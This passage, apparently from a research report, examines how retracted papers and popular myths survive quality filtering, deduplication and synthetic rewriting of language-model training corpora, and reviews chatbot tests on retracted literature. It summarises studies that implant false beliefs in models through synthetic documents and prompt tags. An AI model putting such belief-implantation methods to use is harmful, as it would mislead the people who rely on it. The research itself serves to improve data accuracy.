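The hardest papers to find are those that look sound but rest on retracted ones. A careful systematic review in a good journal has its own valid DOI and no notice against it, even if half of its trials are fraudulent. Most of the reviews that Xu and colleagues found had never been corrected. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case in which researchers took 35 papers that cited a retracted paper and described its methods or results, then examined 161 papers that cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so a search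 of their reference lists would not reveal the problem. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) follows such chains for up to six steps and, by its own measure, reports more severe harm at greater distances.

Direct citations of retracted papers are easier to find, provided the builder uses an outside citation database, since a corpus such as peS2o has hardly any reference lists. But of 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023, Mohasel Arjomandi found that 218,561 (2.1%) cited at least one paper that a journal had retracted by January 2024. Over the next 33 months, journals retracted only 0.3% of the papers with such citations. This was nearly nine times the rate for papers without them, but only about three times the rate when comparing papers from the same journal and year. Of the papers that journals went on to retract, 84% had cited no retracted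 paper.

A paper can depend on a retracted result without being retracted itself, so those rates don't show how many of the 218,561 are unsound. Someone has to read each paper to see how it uses the retracted work. A passing mention in the introduction hardly matters, but if a retracted trial supplies half the data in a meta-analysis, the calculation has to be redone to find out whether the conclusion still holds. Xu and colleagues used 60 trained student volunteers to extract the data for their recalculations. In about four-fifths of the meta-analyses, removing the retracted trials changed neither the direction of the result nor its statistical significance.

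## What quality filters and deduplication let through

Lists of retractions and corrections cover only errors that someone has announced. For the rest, corpus builders depend on general cleaning, mainly quality filters and deduplication. Neither step checks whether a claim is true, but both affect how many copies of it remain, and sometimes they increase an error's share of the corpus.

### Building a quality filter

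Most large corpora now use a classifier as a filter, and there are two common ways to make one.

The older method starts from text the builders already trust. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. A simple classifier then learns to tell trusted documents from ordinary web pages. It scores every web page between 0 and 1, and the builders keep the top-scoring share, perhaps 10%. Meta used Wikipedia as the trusted set for its LLaMA models, and Google used Wikipedia and books for PaLM.

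Newer quality filters are based on a language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Llama 3 70B scored a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The builders then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores, because running the large one on every page would have cost too much. They kept pages that scored at least 3. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

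A quality filter can include accuracy among its criteria. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had a large model label 500,000 French and English web pages as low, medium or high quality. It judged them on content accuracy, which covered factual reliability and the use of credible sources, and on clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A small classifier trained on these labels agreed with the large model on 81% of 10,000 documents, and only 3% of the pages it rated high had a low label from the large model.

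The labels are the weaker part because each page got one label for all six criteria, so clear structure and plenty of detail could make up for a doubtful claim. The credible-sources criterion can even favor pages that repeat an error that has already spread. A page on Alan MacMasters that cites the Daily Mirror and the Bank of England looks better sourced than a forum post that questions his photograph.

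### What the score measures

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much writing style affects the scores that three educational classifiers give to web pages. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. With a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas compared.

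Some of this increase may be justified, since a tidy page is easier to learn from than one full of menus and slogans. The rewriting model probably also changed some of the content, as the paper acknowledges. But it was supposed to keep the facts the same, so the higher scores are little evidence of greater accuracy.

The bias seems to start with the labels from a large Llama model. For 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot, human raters using the same instructions scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. These were extreme cases, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

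For the older kind of filter, the mathematics points the same way. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its score for a document x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of such a document in the trusted set and p_web(x) its probability on the ordinary web. A kind of page that is nine times as likely in the trusted set scores 0.9. A false sentence lowers the score only if it makes the page look more like the ordinary web, and a wrong name in an encyclopedic sentence doesn't.

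The formula also explains why, as Nait Saada and colleagues filtered more strictly, their models generally got better at answering school science questions but often got worse at predicting the trusted text itself. Pages score higher when they are unlike the ordinary web, so strict filtering picks out an unusual part of the trusted set's style instead of matching the whole set. In one experiment, they used the top 20% of a web corpus as a new trusted set, filtered the corpus again with it, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% answered 53.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new trusted set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad pages.

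Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether quality-filter scores really measure quality. When they damaged text by shuffling its words, models trained on cleaner text usually did better, even on the damaged text. Training on pages with higher filter scores gave no such general advantage on lower-scoring pages. The researchers therefore think the scores are closer to measuring similarity in style or subject.

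### The case for filtering

Filters do improve models, including at answering factual questions. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares models trained on equal amounts of text from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, another filtered web corpus. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on three tests of academic and scientific knowledge, and the DCLM model on two tests of common sense. An earlier experiment in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) removed the highest-scoring text instead of the lowest. Questions based on Wikipedia and web pages were among the tasks where performance fell most.

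Reference-style text is probably also more accurate on average, as trusted sources generally are, so a filter that favors it can reduce errors without checking any claims. If 2% of the claims in reference-style text and 10% of those elsewhere were false (invented figures), keeping more reference-style text would lower the error rate of the whole corpus. Developers have used similar reasoning to give extra weight to their most reliable sources, which *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as a way to reduce false answers.

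Test scores may exaggerate the benefit of quality filtering. Godey and colleagues found that quality classifiers tend to give very high scores to web pages containing leaked test questions, so filtering can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Their own filter, which selected for good writing instead of educational value, produced models that wrote better text but had lower test scores. Still, leaks are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, and a builder who gave up filtering would have to train on a lot of junk.

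These are all averages over thousands of questions. The outcome for a particular false claim depends mainly on which kind of page repeats it and which kind corrects it.

### An invented example

Suppose 40 reference-style pages repeat a myth and 1,000 informal pages, such as forum threads and personal blogs, correct it. Before filtering, about 4% of these pages repeat the myth. If a quality filter keeps 60% of the reference-style pages but only 2% of the informal ones, 24 pages with the myth and 20 with the correction remain, so the myth's share rises to about 55%.

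Filtering multiplies the odds in favour of the myth by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 30 here. The table gives two more invented cases.

| Pages before filtering | Pass rates | Pages after filtering | Myth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myth on 40 reference-style pages, correction on 1,000 informal ones | 60% and 2% | 24 and 20 | Rises from 4% to 55% |
| The same pages, with a smaller gap in pass rates | 8% and 2% | About 3 and 20 | Rises from 4% to 14% |
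| Myth on 1,000 informal pages, correction on 40 reference-style ones | 2% and 60% | 20 and 24 | Falls from 96% to 45% |

The 60% and 2% rates are guesses on either side of a real average. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that about 8% of FineWeb's pre-2022 text and nearly 10% of its later text scored at least 3. Style alone may not explain a gap of 58 percentage points. The second row uses a gap of six points, close to what Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found when they changed only the style. The damage in that row is much smaller.

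The last row presumably describes the more common situation, since most popular myths appear more often on forums than in encyclopedias. The same filter helps a lot in that case, but it does harm when an error has already entered reference works and the people who noticed it wrote somewhere less respectable, as happened with the toaster.

Some builders also tighten the filter as training goes on. *IMU-1* (2026) describes raising the threshold for web pages from 2.75 in the first stage to 3.2 in the second. If the gap in pass rates widens at higher scores, the myth's share of the data would grow further in the later stage.

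### Deduplication removes copies but keeps rewordings

Deduplication could undo the damage in this example by reducing the 24 surviving pages to one, but only if the pages share most of their wording.

For their French web text, Godey and colleagues compared documents by their runs of 13 words, using the hashing method that Metales and colleagues applied to news. With their settings, two documents that have a share s of their runs in common are flagged as a possible match with probability

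1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

which is about 95% when they share 80% of their runs and 24% when they share 60%. The language-model rewrites in the news study shared only about 5% of even their five-word runs with the originals. At that level the probability is practically zero, so all 24 pages would remain if their writers had used their own words.

Builders generally want deduplication to keep reworded texts, because different wordings help a model learn. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) includes instructions for a model that looks for near-duplicates, and under them, texts on the same topic in different words explicitly don't count.

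Deduplication can remove more copies of a correction than of the mistake it corrects. Suppose 40 newspapers reprint an agency's correction word for word, while 40 bloggers retell the original mistake in their own words. Deduplication might leave one copy of the correction and all 40 versions of the mistake. Copies of official notices are especially likely to be removed, since people usually reproduce them exactly.

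Even word-for-word copies sometimes survive. FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of successive web snapshots, and its builders removed duplicates within each snapshot separately. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear many times. TxT360's builders instead removed duplicates across all 99 snapshots, which eliminated 80% of the text. To avoid losing valuable pages, they proposed "rehydration", which repeats each remaining document in proportion to how many duplicates it had. Godey and colleagues took their English web text from TxT360 and also adopted rehydration. The method makes sense if people mostly copy useful pages, but it gives the same extra weight to a widely copied hoax.

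### When language models rewrite the corpus

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite web pages as training text, because the largest models need more good text than people have written. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) use two methods, rephrasing a page and converting it into a different form, such as questions and answers. By their measure, adding these versions got three to five times as much out of a small corpus as repeating the original pages.

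Rewriting a page can help its errors get through in two ways. The rewritten page may pass a filter that rejected the original, as some of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's pages did. One page can also become several versions that deduplication won't merge. Some projects rewrite rejected pages on purpose. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, built a French medical corpus this way, partly to recover useful content from pages that had failed one of their filters. They first had a model discard pages with too little medical content, so that it would not have to make any up.

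Rewriting can also introduce new errors. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* includes a table of factual errors found in synthetic text, and *It's All Training* (2026) warns that a model trained on such text can pick up whatever the generating model made up. Huang and colleagues told their model not to invent any medical facts or values. They were especially strict because models of the kind they were building are usually trained on the same corpus several times, which would repeat any invented fact. A rewrite could also make a cautious statement sound certain, as authors did in the muscle disease papers Greenberg studied, and a program could do this to millions of pages in one run.

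Yu and Xiong trained their rewriting models, which have only about a billion parameters, with a reward for staying faithful to the source. A rephrased text had to stay close to the original in meaning and structure and be no more than 25% longer. For other forms of rewriting, another small model judged whether the output was faithful, and its judgments matched a larger model's labels 95% of the time.

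This should reduce invented facts, but it can't correct errors that were already in the source. If a page credits MacMasters with inventing the toaster, only a version that names him earns the reward.

The corpus described in *It's All Training* takes rewriting much further. It is entirely synthetic and based mostly on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and its builders generated 100 queries, with answers, from each passage. They then asked their models questions on 500 of the articles' subjects and checked the answers against the same articles. For one model with 600 million parameters, 79% of the checkable statements agreed with Wikipedia, compared with 66% for a similar-sized model trained on over 200 times as much text. This is good evidence that the model learned what the articles contain, but not that the articles are right, because an answer that repeated an article's error would be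 marked correct.

However, 58,000 articles are few enough to check in ways that nobody could apply to the whole web. Most are on a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, so they are probably watched more closely than an article on an obscure inventor. If someone finds an error, the builders can correct the passage and regenerate its 100 queries and answers.

*AFCS* (2026) suggests another place to check. In ordinary rewriting, the model selects facts from the page as it writes, so it may drop a qualification such as "in hospital". AFCS instead selects facts from the source first, then has a model write text around them. A builder could compare the selected facts with known corrections before generating any text.

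### Scoring accuracy directly

A filter could also score accuracy separately, so that good writing doesn't make up for false claims. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, tried this on educational web pages. They showed the language model GPT-4.1-mini pairs of excerpts and asked which was better on each of six criteria. One was factual accuracy, which they defined as correctness, precision, internal consistency and an absence of unsupported claims. A smaller model then learned to give each text a score of its own, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

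P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_j − s_i))

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of texts i and j. If j scores 2 points higher than i, the predicted probability that GPT-4.1-mini prefers j is 88%.

The best version matched GPT-4.1-mini's choices 91.7% of the time on average across the six criteria. It scored 322 million documents in about three days on 32 processors. Garrod and colleagues kept the 16% that were above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. Training on these documents raised a model's average score on nine tests from 38.1% to 39.0%.

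The improvement may have little to do with accuracy. The researchers accidentally made another selection with a looser threshold for accuracy and a stricter one for teaching structure, and it scored slightly higher, at 39.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking could be due to chance. Scores on the broadest tests of academic knowledge hardly changed.

The 91.7% measures agreement with GPT-4.1-mini, and nobody checked that model's choices against established facts. Suppose GPT-4.1-mini had learned from the web that MacMasters invented the toaster. Given one excerpt that credits him and an equally well-written one that calls him a hoax, it would probably choose the first as more accurate. The smaller model would learn to do the same, and its agreement score would go up. The filter would then tend to remove the correction, leaving the corpus less accurate on this claim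 than if no filter had been used.

Filtering documents by GPT-4.1-mini's judgments would help against errors the model doesn't share, such as an implausible number or a page that contradicts itself. Those are probably the majority, so the corpus could well become more accurate overall. But the errors most likely to get through are those that trusted sources often repeat, because the model learned from those sources too. A single wrong date in a long article may also get through, because the document's score is an average over all its passages.

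Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) compares two models' judgements of factuality with GPT-4o's, which it treats as the reference. Models trained on much the same web text may agree because they share an error, just as two newspapers may agree because they ran the same agency story. In some tests, the judges could also consult the original web text, which helps them notice invented details but not mistakes in the original.

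*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) does support using a model's internal estimate of what is true to filter data for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after the main one. This filter left in more unsupported claims than checking against outside documents did, but the resulting model gave more factual answers, as measured against those same documents. Perhaps training on facts that are new to a model makes it more likely to guess. If so, this filter could reduce new mistakes, but it would still keep any false claim that the model already rates as true. Catching those claims requires information from outside the model's training, such as a dated correction notice.

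## Deleting, replacing or labelling a known error before training

A corpus builder who has matched a correction notice to a document can delete the document, replace the faulty text or add a label. The best choice depends partly on how models learn from contradictory text, because the corpus will usually contain other copies of the error.

A known error is worth deleting, replacing or labelling before training, because later training doesn't remove it by itself. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then continued training them on text that didn't mention the countries in those statements. The false answers did not fade, and in one set of models they rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the true statements restored a preference for the right capital in at least 96% of comparisons,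 though decisions that depended on these facts didn't always recover.

### Repetition

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how the share of false statements in training data affects a model's answers. They further trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements of 52 well-established facts. In some statements they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck. The statements imitated encyclopedias, news reports, academic papers, forum posts and social media.

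When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. Typically another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. Excluding those, very roughly 10% of answers were false when 10% of the statements were, and around 40% when 50% were. So the models came fairly close to reproducing the mix in their new training text, although they had already learned many of the right answers. A model would keep its original answer through a long stretch of training and then switch quickly.

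These conditions were harsh because the new training text contained only these facts, with several hundred examples of each, whereas a wrong number in an EU directive may appear in only a handful of documents among billions. Gracia found no effect under more ordinary conditions when he compared a legal language model, whose training text included the uncorrected EU acts, with the general model it was built from. The legal model assigned a higher probability to the erroneous wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs of passages, and the general model did so in 54.6%. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would prefer the errors at least five percentage points more often. An error in a training corpus therefore doesn't always have a measurable effect on the model.

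It also matters whether the false statements agree with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution his error generator could produce:

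share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, a modest preference for the truth. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, showing no preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no such preference in either case. The 86-million-parameter model did score 55.6% against a different false rule, an exception for which Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

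A copied error resembles the consistent rule because every copy makes the same mistake, though mathematical problems are only an analogy for claims about toasters. Even if a model is no more likely to learn true claims than false ones, scattered mistakes do less harm than copied ones. Suppose 50 pages give the right date for an invention and 50 give a wrong one. If the wrong pages are split evenly among ten dates, a model that reproduces these frequencies will give the right date a probability of 50% and each wrong date 5%. If all 50 wrong pages copied their date from the same encyclopedia, that date will be as probable as the right one.

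### The reliability of the source

A model might compensate for this by learning less from sources that are often wrong. In 2024 there was some evidence that this could happen. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

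1. The model saw definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about them. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Definitions with tag A always fitted the answers, and definitions with tag B never did. If tag A introduced xyz as Cleopatra, for example, the answers described xyz as a queen.
2. The model saw definitions of new aliases, some with tag A and some with tag B, but no questions or answers about them.

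The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases, and it answered more accurately when the definition had carried tag A. The tags meant nothing in themselves, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, definitions with a completely new tag worked better than those with tag A, and they could not explain why. In another test, tag A marked true definitions and tag B marked false ones only 95% of the time. The model then learned more from tag A's false definitions than from tag B's true ones. If real training works this way, a model that learns to rely on good sources will also pick up their occasional mistakes more readily.

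A later test with more realistic documents found little sign that a source's apparent standing matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write thousands of documents supporting a false claim and trained other models on them. They then revised the documents to name famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. These changes did not affect how far the trained models accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered much more whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly.

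The two studies can both be right, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues first taught their model which tag was reliable, while Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever their models had already learned about well-known institutions. But a builder shouldn't count on a model to discount claims from poor sources.

### Deletion

Deletion is the simplest way to deal with a retracted paper. Once a program has matched the paper to a list of retractions, the corpus builder can remove it without knowing the correct result. Removing even the roughly 12,000 retracted papers in peS2o would shrink a large corpus only slightly.

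The main weakness of deletion is that the documents citing the paper remain. If 40 later papers repeat a fabricated trial's finding and 10 dispute it, deleting the trial reduces the share of supporting documents from 41 of 51 (80.4%) to 40 of 50 (80%). If models behave as they did in Churina's experiments, a change this small would barely affect their answers. Deleting the 40 papers as well would have more effect, but most of them probably also contain sound results.

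Deletion can also remove accurate text. If a journal retracted a paper only for plagiarism and the corpus lacks the original work, the retracted paper may be the corpus's only record of a valid result.

Deleting a whole law or technical standard because of one wrong number is usually disproportionate. A model trained without the official text would have to learn its contents from web pages that quote it, some of which repeat the error.

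### Replacement

Replacement removes the error and puts the right answer in its place. Tian and Rizoiu's study of the 2019–20 Australian bushfires gives a rare comparison with deletion. Facebook posts had said that New South Wales police arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 had been charged over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

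The researchers trained versions of one model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text in the same positions, which can stand in for deletion. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, and for the number of people charged. They checked each reported number against thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true figure.

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests | Threshold checks with a wrong result |
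|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |

Deletion and replacement worked about equally well against the story of mass arrests. Replacement did better on the number, but no model gave the correct figure of 24 at the end of training. The study covers one claim, with three training runs for each kind of text, so it is only weak evidence that replacement is better in general.

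Correcting only part of an error can leave most of the damage in place. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but kept the wrong wording, "arrests for arson", still led to claims of arson arrests in 58% of answers. Passages with the inflated number and the correct wording led to no such claims.

Laws and standards are the best candidates for replacement because official bodies publish the right wording. For an EU law, a builder can use the consolidated version or substitute the passage given in the corrigendum. The consolidated version also includes later amendments, so substituting the passage is better for anyone who wants the law as it originally applied. Programs can do much of this work, but Gracia's search could distinguish the wrong wording from the right one for only 70% of the corrections to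 acts in the legal dataset, and for fewer than half of the English ones. A person or a more capable program would have to handle the rest.

Errors in scientific papers are harder to replace. If a journal has corrected a table and posted a new version, the corpus builder can use it. But a paper with invented data has no correct version. If a language model wrote a plausible one, the corpus would contain made-up research under the names of real scientists.

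### Labels in training

Labelling keeps the document and adds its status. This preserves the historical record and makes the document easy to find if a builder later wants to delete or replace it. But a label stored in a database field has no effect on training unless someone also writes it into the text the model learns from.

There is a precedent for labelling documents in training data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then leaving the addresses out so that the finished model would work without them. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A retraction label might group retracted papers in the same way, but wouldn't necessarily make a model treat their findings as false.

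Slocum and colleagues tested explicit warnings. Their standard method is to train a model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then measure "belief", or how far the model answers and acts as if the claim were true. Some claims are plausible, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, while others are egregious, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

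In one test, every document began with a disclaimer. The short version said the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

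The models could understand the warnings, and they easily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But training on the text made little use of that ability. One likely reason is that a disclaimer doesn't change the text that follows it. To predict a sentence about Roman concrete absorbing methane, the model has to learn that association whether or not a warning comes first.

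Slocum and colleagues found one kind of warning that worked. They turned the training material into conversations, each with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. When they questioned the model without that instruction, it no longer accepted the claim. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the model's belief but didn't always prevent it. Corpus builders could hardly turn every retracted paper into a role-playing exercise, but the result suggests that the form of a label matters.

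Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They used documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by a tag stating its claim. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the model simple questions about them. After training on 10,000 claims, the model treated the new ones as its own knowledge in 86% of answers, compared with 9% before training. So a model can learn from a tag how to treat a claim, though a retraction label would have to mark findings to reject rather than accept.

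Neither experiment used ordinary retraction labels. Slocum's models were trained on thousands of documents supporting one claim, and the disclaimers identified errors without giving the right answer. A correction label on a law, such as "for one year, read two years", gives the right answer and could work better. A few thousand labelled papers among millions of sound ones might also have a different effect. For now, a builder who labels a false document and trains on it should still expect the model to learn much of its content.

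### Labels in the prompt

Labels work far better when the model reads them along with a question. Gracia showed five models the published and corrected passages for 59 serious corrections to EU law, side by side, and asked which one was correct and applied. He asked about each pair in both orders and under three conditions, for a total of 1,770 answers.

With no other information, the models chose the corrected text 53.4% of the time, little better than chance. Naming the law made no difference. Their choices depended mostly on the order of the passages. The four larger models picked the second passage in 82–95% of cases, and they chose the same text in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs.

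Gracia then labelled one passage as the original and the other as the corrigendum, with their dates. The four larger models now chose the corrected text in 99–100% of cases and were consistent for 235 of the 236 pairs. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, reached only 65%. Where a model had earlier given the erroneous version from memory, it chose the corrected one 48% of the time without labels and 91% with them.

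This was an easy test, as Gracia acknowledges, because the prompt explained that one passage came from a corrigendum and the label identified which. The prompt also included both versions, while a search may find only the old one. But the contrast with the disclaimers makes sense, because a label helps a model choose between two passages but is of little use for predicting the text of a false document. A status label is therefore worth recording even if it does nothing in training, since it can later be added to a prompt.

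### Keeping documents that refute a myth

Searching a corpus for a myth also finds the pages that debunk it. The search may find these more reliably than pages that repeat the myth, because debunkers usually name the story and quote it exactly. Deleting every page that mentions Alan MacMasters and toasters would remove the BBC's investigation along with the Daily Mirror's list, but would miss a page that credits "a Scottish engineer" with the first electric toaster in 1893.

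Suppose a corpus has 100 pages that repeat a myth and 50 that refute it, and a search for the myth by name finds 80 of the first group and all 50 of the second. Deleting everything the search finds leaves 20 pages that repeat the myth and none that refute it. The corpus now has fewer copies of the error, but the share of pages about the myth that support it has risen from 67% to 100%.

Refutations are also useful in themselves, because people will go on reading about MacMasters in old books and asking chatbots about him. A model trained on the refutations can explain the hoax, but if the training data never mentions him, the model's answer may be a guess.

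A drawback of refuting an error is that the refutation repeats the false claim, and models don't always learn much from being told that something is false. Besides the disclaimer results, evidence for this comes from a small experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which used statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. Their model learned more from the "is" statements when tested with direct questions about who the alias was. The "is" statements had no advantage on questions about the person's life, such as which country they lived in.

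Unlike a false document with a warning at the top, a good refutation states the right answer and gives reasons. In the experiment with capitals, training on true statements corrected the models' answers, but leaving out the false ones didn't. This suggests favouring pages that state the correct fact plainly, such as one that gives the real iron content of fresh spinach rather than only calling the inflated figure a myth. None of these experiments used ordinary debunking articles, so the effect of such articles in a real corpus is still uncertain.

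### Choosing by type of error

The table applies these findings to common cases. Nobody has tested these rules together in a full training run, so they are a starting point for a builder's own tests.

| Type of document | Suggested treatment | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Law with a corrigendum | Replace the faulty passage and keep the corrigendum | Other websites may have copied the old wording |
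| Technical standard with a verified erratum | Replace the faulty passage | Some errata fix only typing mistakes and can wait |
| Paper with a published correction | Use the journal's corrected version | An older version or preprint may also be in the corpus |
| Paper retracted for invented or unreliable results | Delete the paper and keep the notice | Papers that repeat the findings will remain |
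| Paper retracted only for plagiarism or duplicate publication | Keep one copy, preferably the original | The notice may also list doubts about the data |
| Paper with an expression of concern | Keep it with a status label, or leave it out if the claim is important | The journal may retract or clear it before the next training run |
| Review that pools retracted trials | Keep it if the conclusion holds without them | Someone has to redo the calculation |
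| Web page that repeats a myth as fact | Correct the whole claim, or delete the page if it has little other value | A search by name alone will also find refutations |
| Page that explains and refutes a myth | Keep it | Pages that also give the right answer are more useful |
| Historical document with an outdated claim | Keep it with its date | Later text should give the current answer |

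## Answering from an index that holds copies and retracted papers

A retrieval index is easier to correct than a trained model, and the system gets another chance to catch an error whenever someone asks a question. A careful system would work roughly like this:

1. Record each document's status and copy chain when it enters the index.
2. Retrieve passages that bear on the question.
3. Look up the status of those passages again.
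4. Group the copies and keep one passage from each chain.
5. Weigh the sources that remain.
6. Write the answer and say how many independent sources support it.
7. Attach the citations and check them.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, so it is uncertain how well they would work together. Most products researchers have tested seem to skip at least the status checks.

### Tests with retracted papers

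Without status data, a system depends on what the model retained from training, and Thelwall's test of offline models found that they had retained information about few retractions. An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model takes a retraction into account when nobody asks about it. In September 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. About two-thirds had a retraction notice, and journals had corrected, replaced or questioned most of the others.

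The researchers asked the model to score each article's quality from 1 to 4, thirty times, without web access. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles averaged between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). Only eight of the articles first received serious criticism after the model's training data ended.

Thelwall and colleagues then took 61 claims from the retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1% called it false. A claim from a retracted article can still be true, but one of these claims, about the earliest known cheetah, rested on a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. The model more often doubted claims on some medical topics. It doubted five claims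 every time, three of them about COVID-19.

Two other articles entered the scoring test by mistake, with a retraction notice in place of an abstract. Their average scores were 1.01 and 1.13. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model can use a retraction notice when it is in the prompt.

(The study has already changed a little in the retelling. Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted* describes all 217 articles as retracted. It also reports an objection from the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, who points out that people have trouble too, because journals and universities are reluctant to mark retractions properly.)

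Asking a chatbot directly which papers have been retracted doesn't solve the problem. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Clinical Anesthesia* in October 2025. The researchers gave each chatbot a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with a very large number of retractions, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt.

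On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, so the author's reputation may have partly influenced the results. Even if a chatbot found 25 of the 50 and raised an average number of false alarms, about three in ten of its flags would be wrong. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers contained hedges such as "worth double-checking", which Metze considers useless in practice.

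Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), ran a test closer to ordinary use. Between June and September 2025, they tried the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. For each article, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. They made each request twice.

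| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted article in a topic overview without warning (of 15) | Answers whose mark changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity (July 2025) | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
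| ScienceOS (July 2025) | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus (July 2025) | 0 | 6 | 19 |

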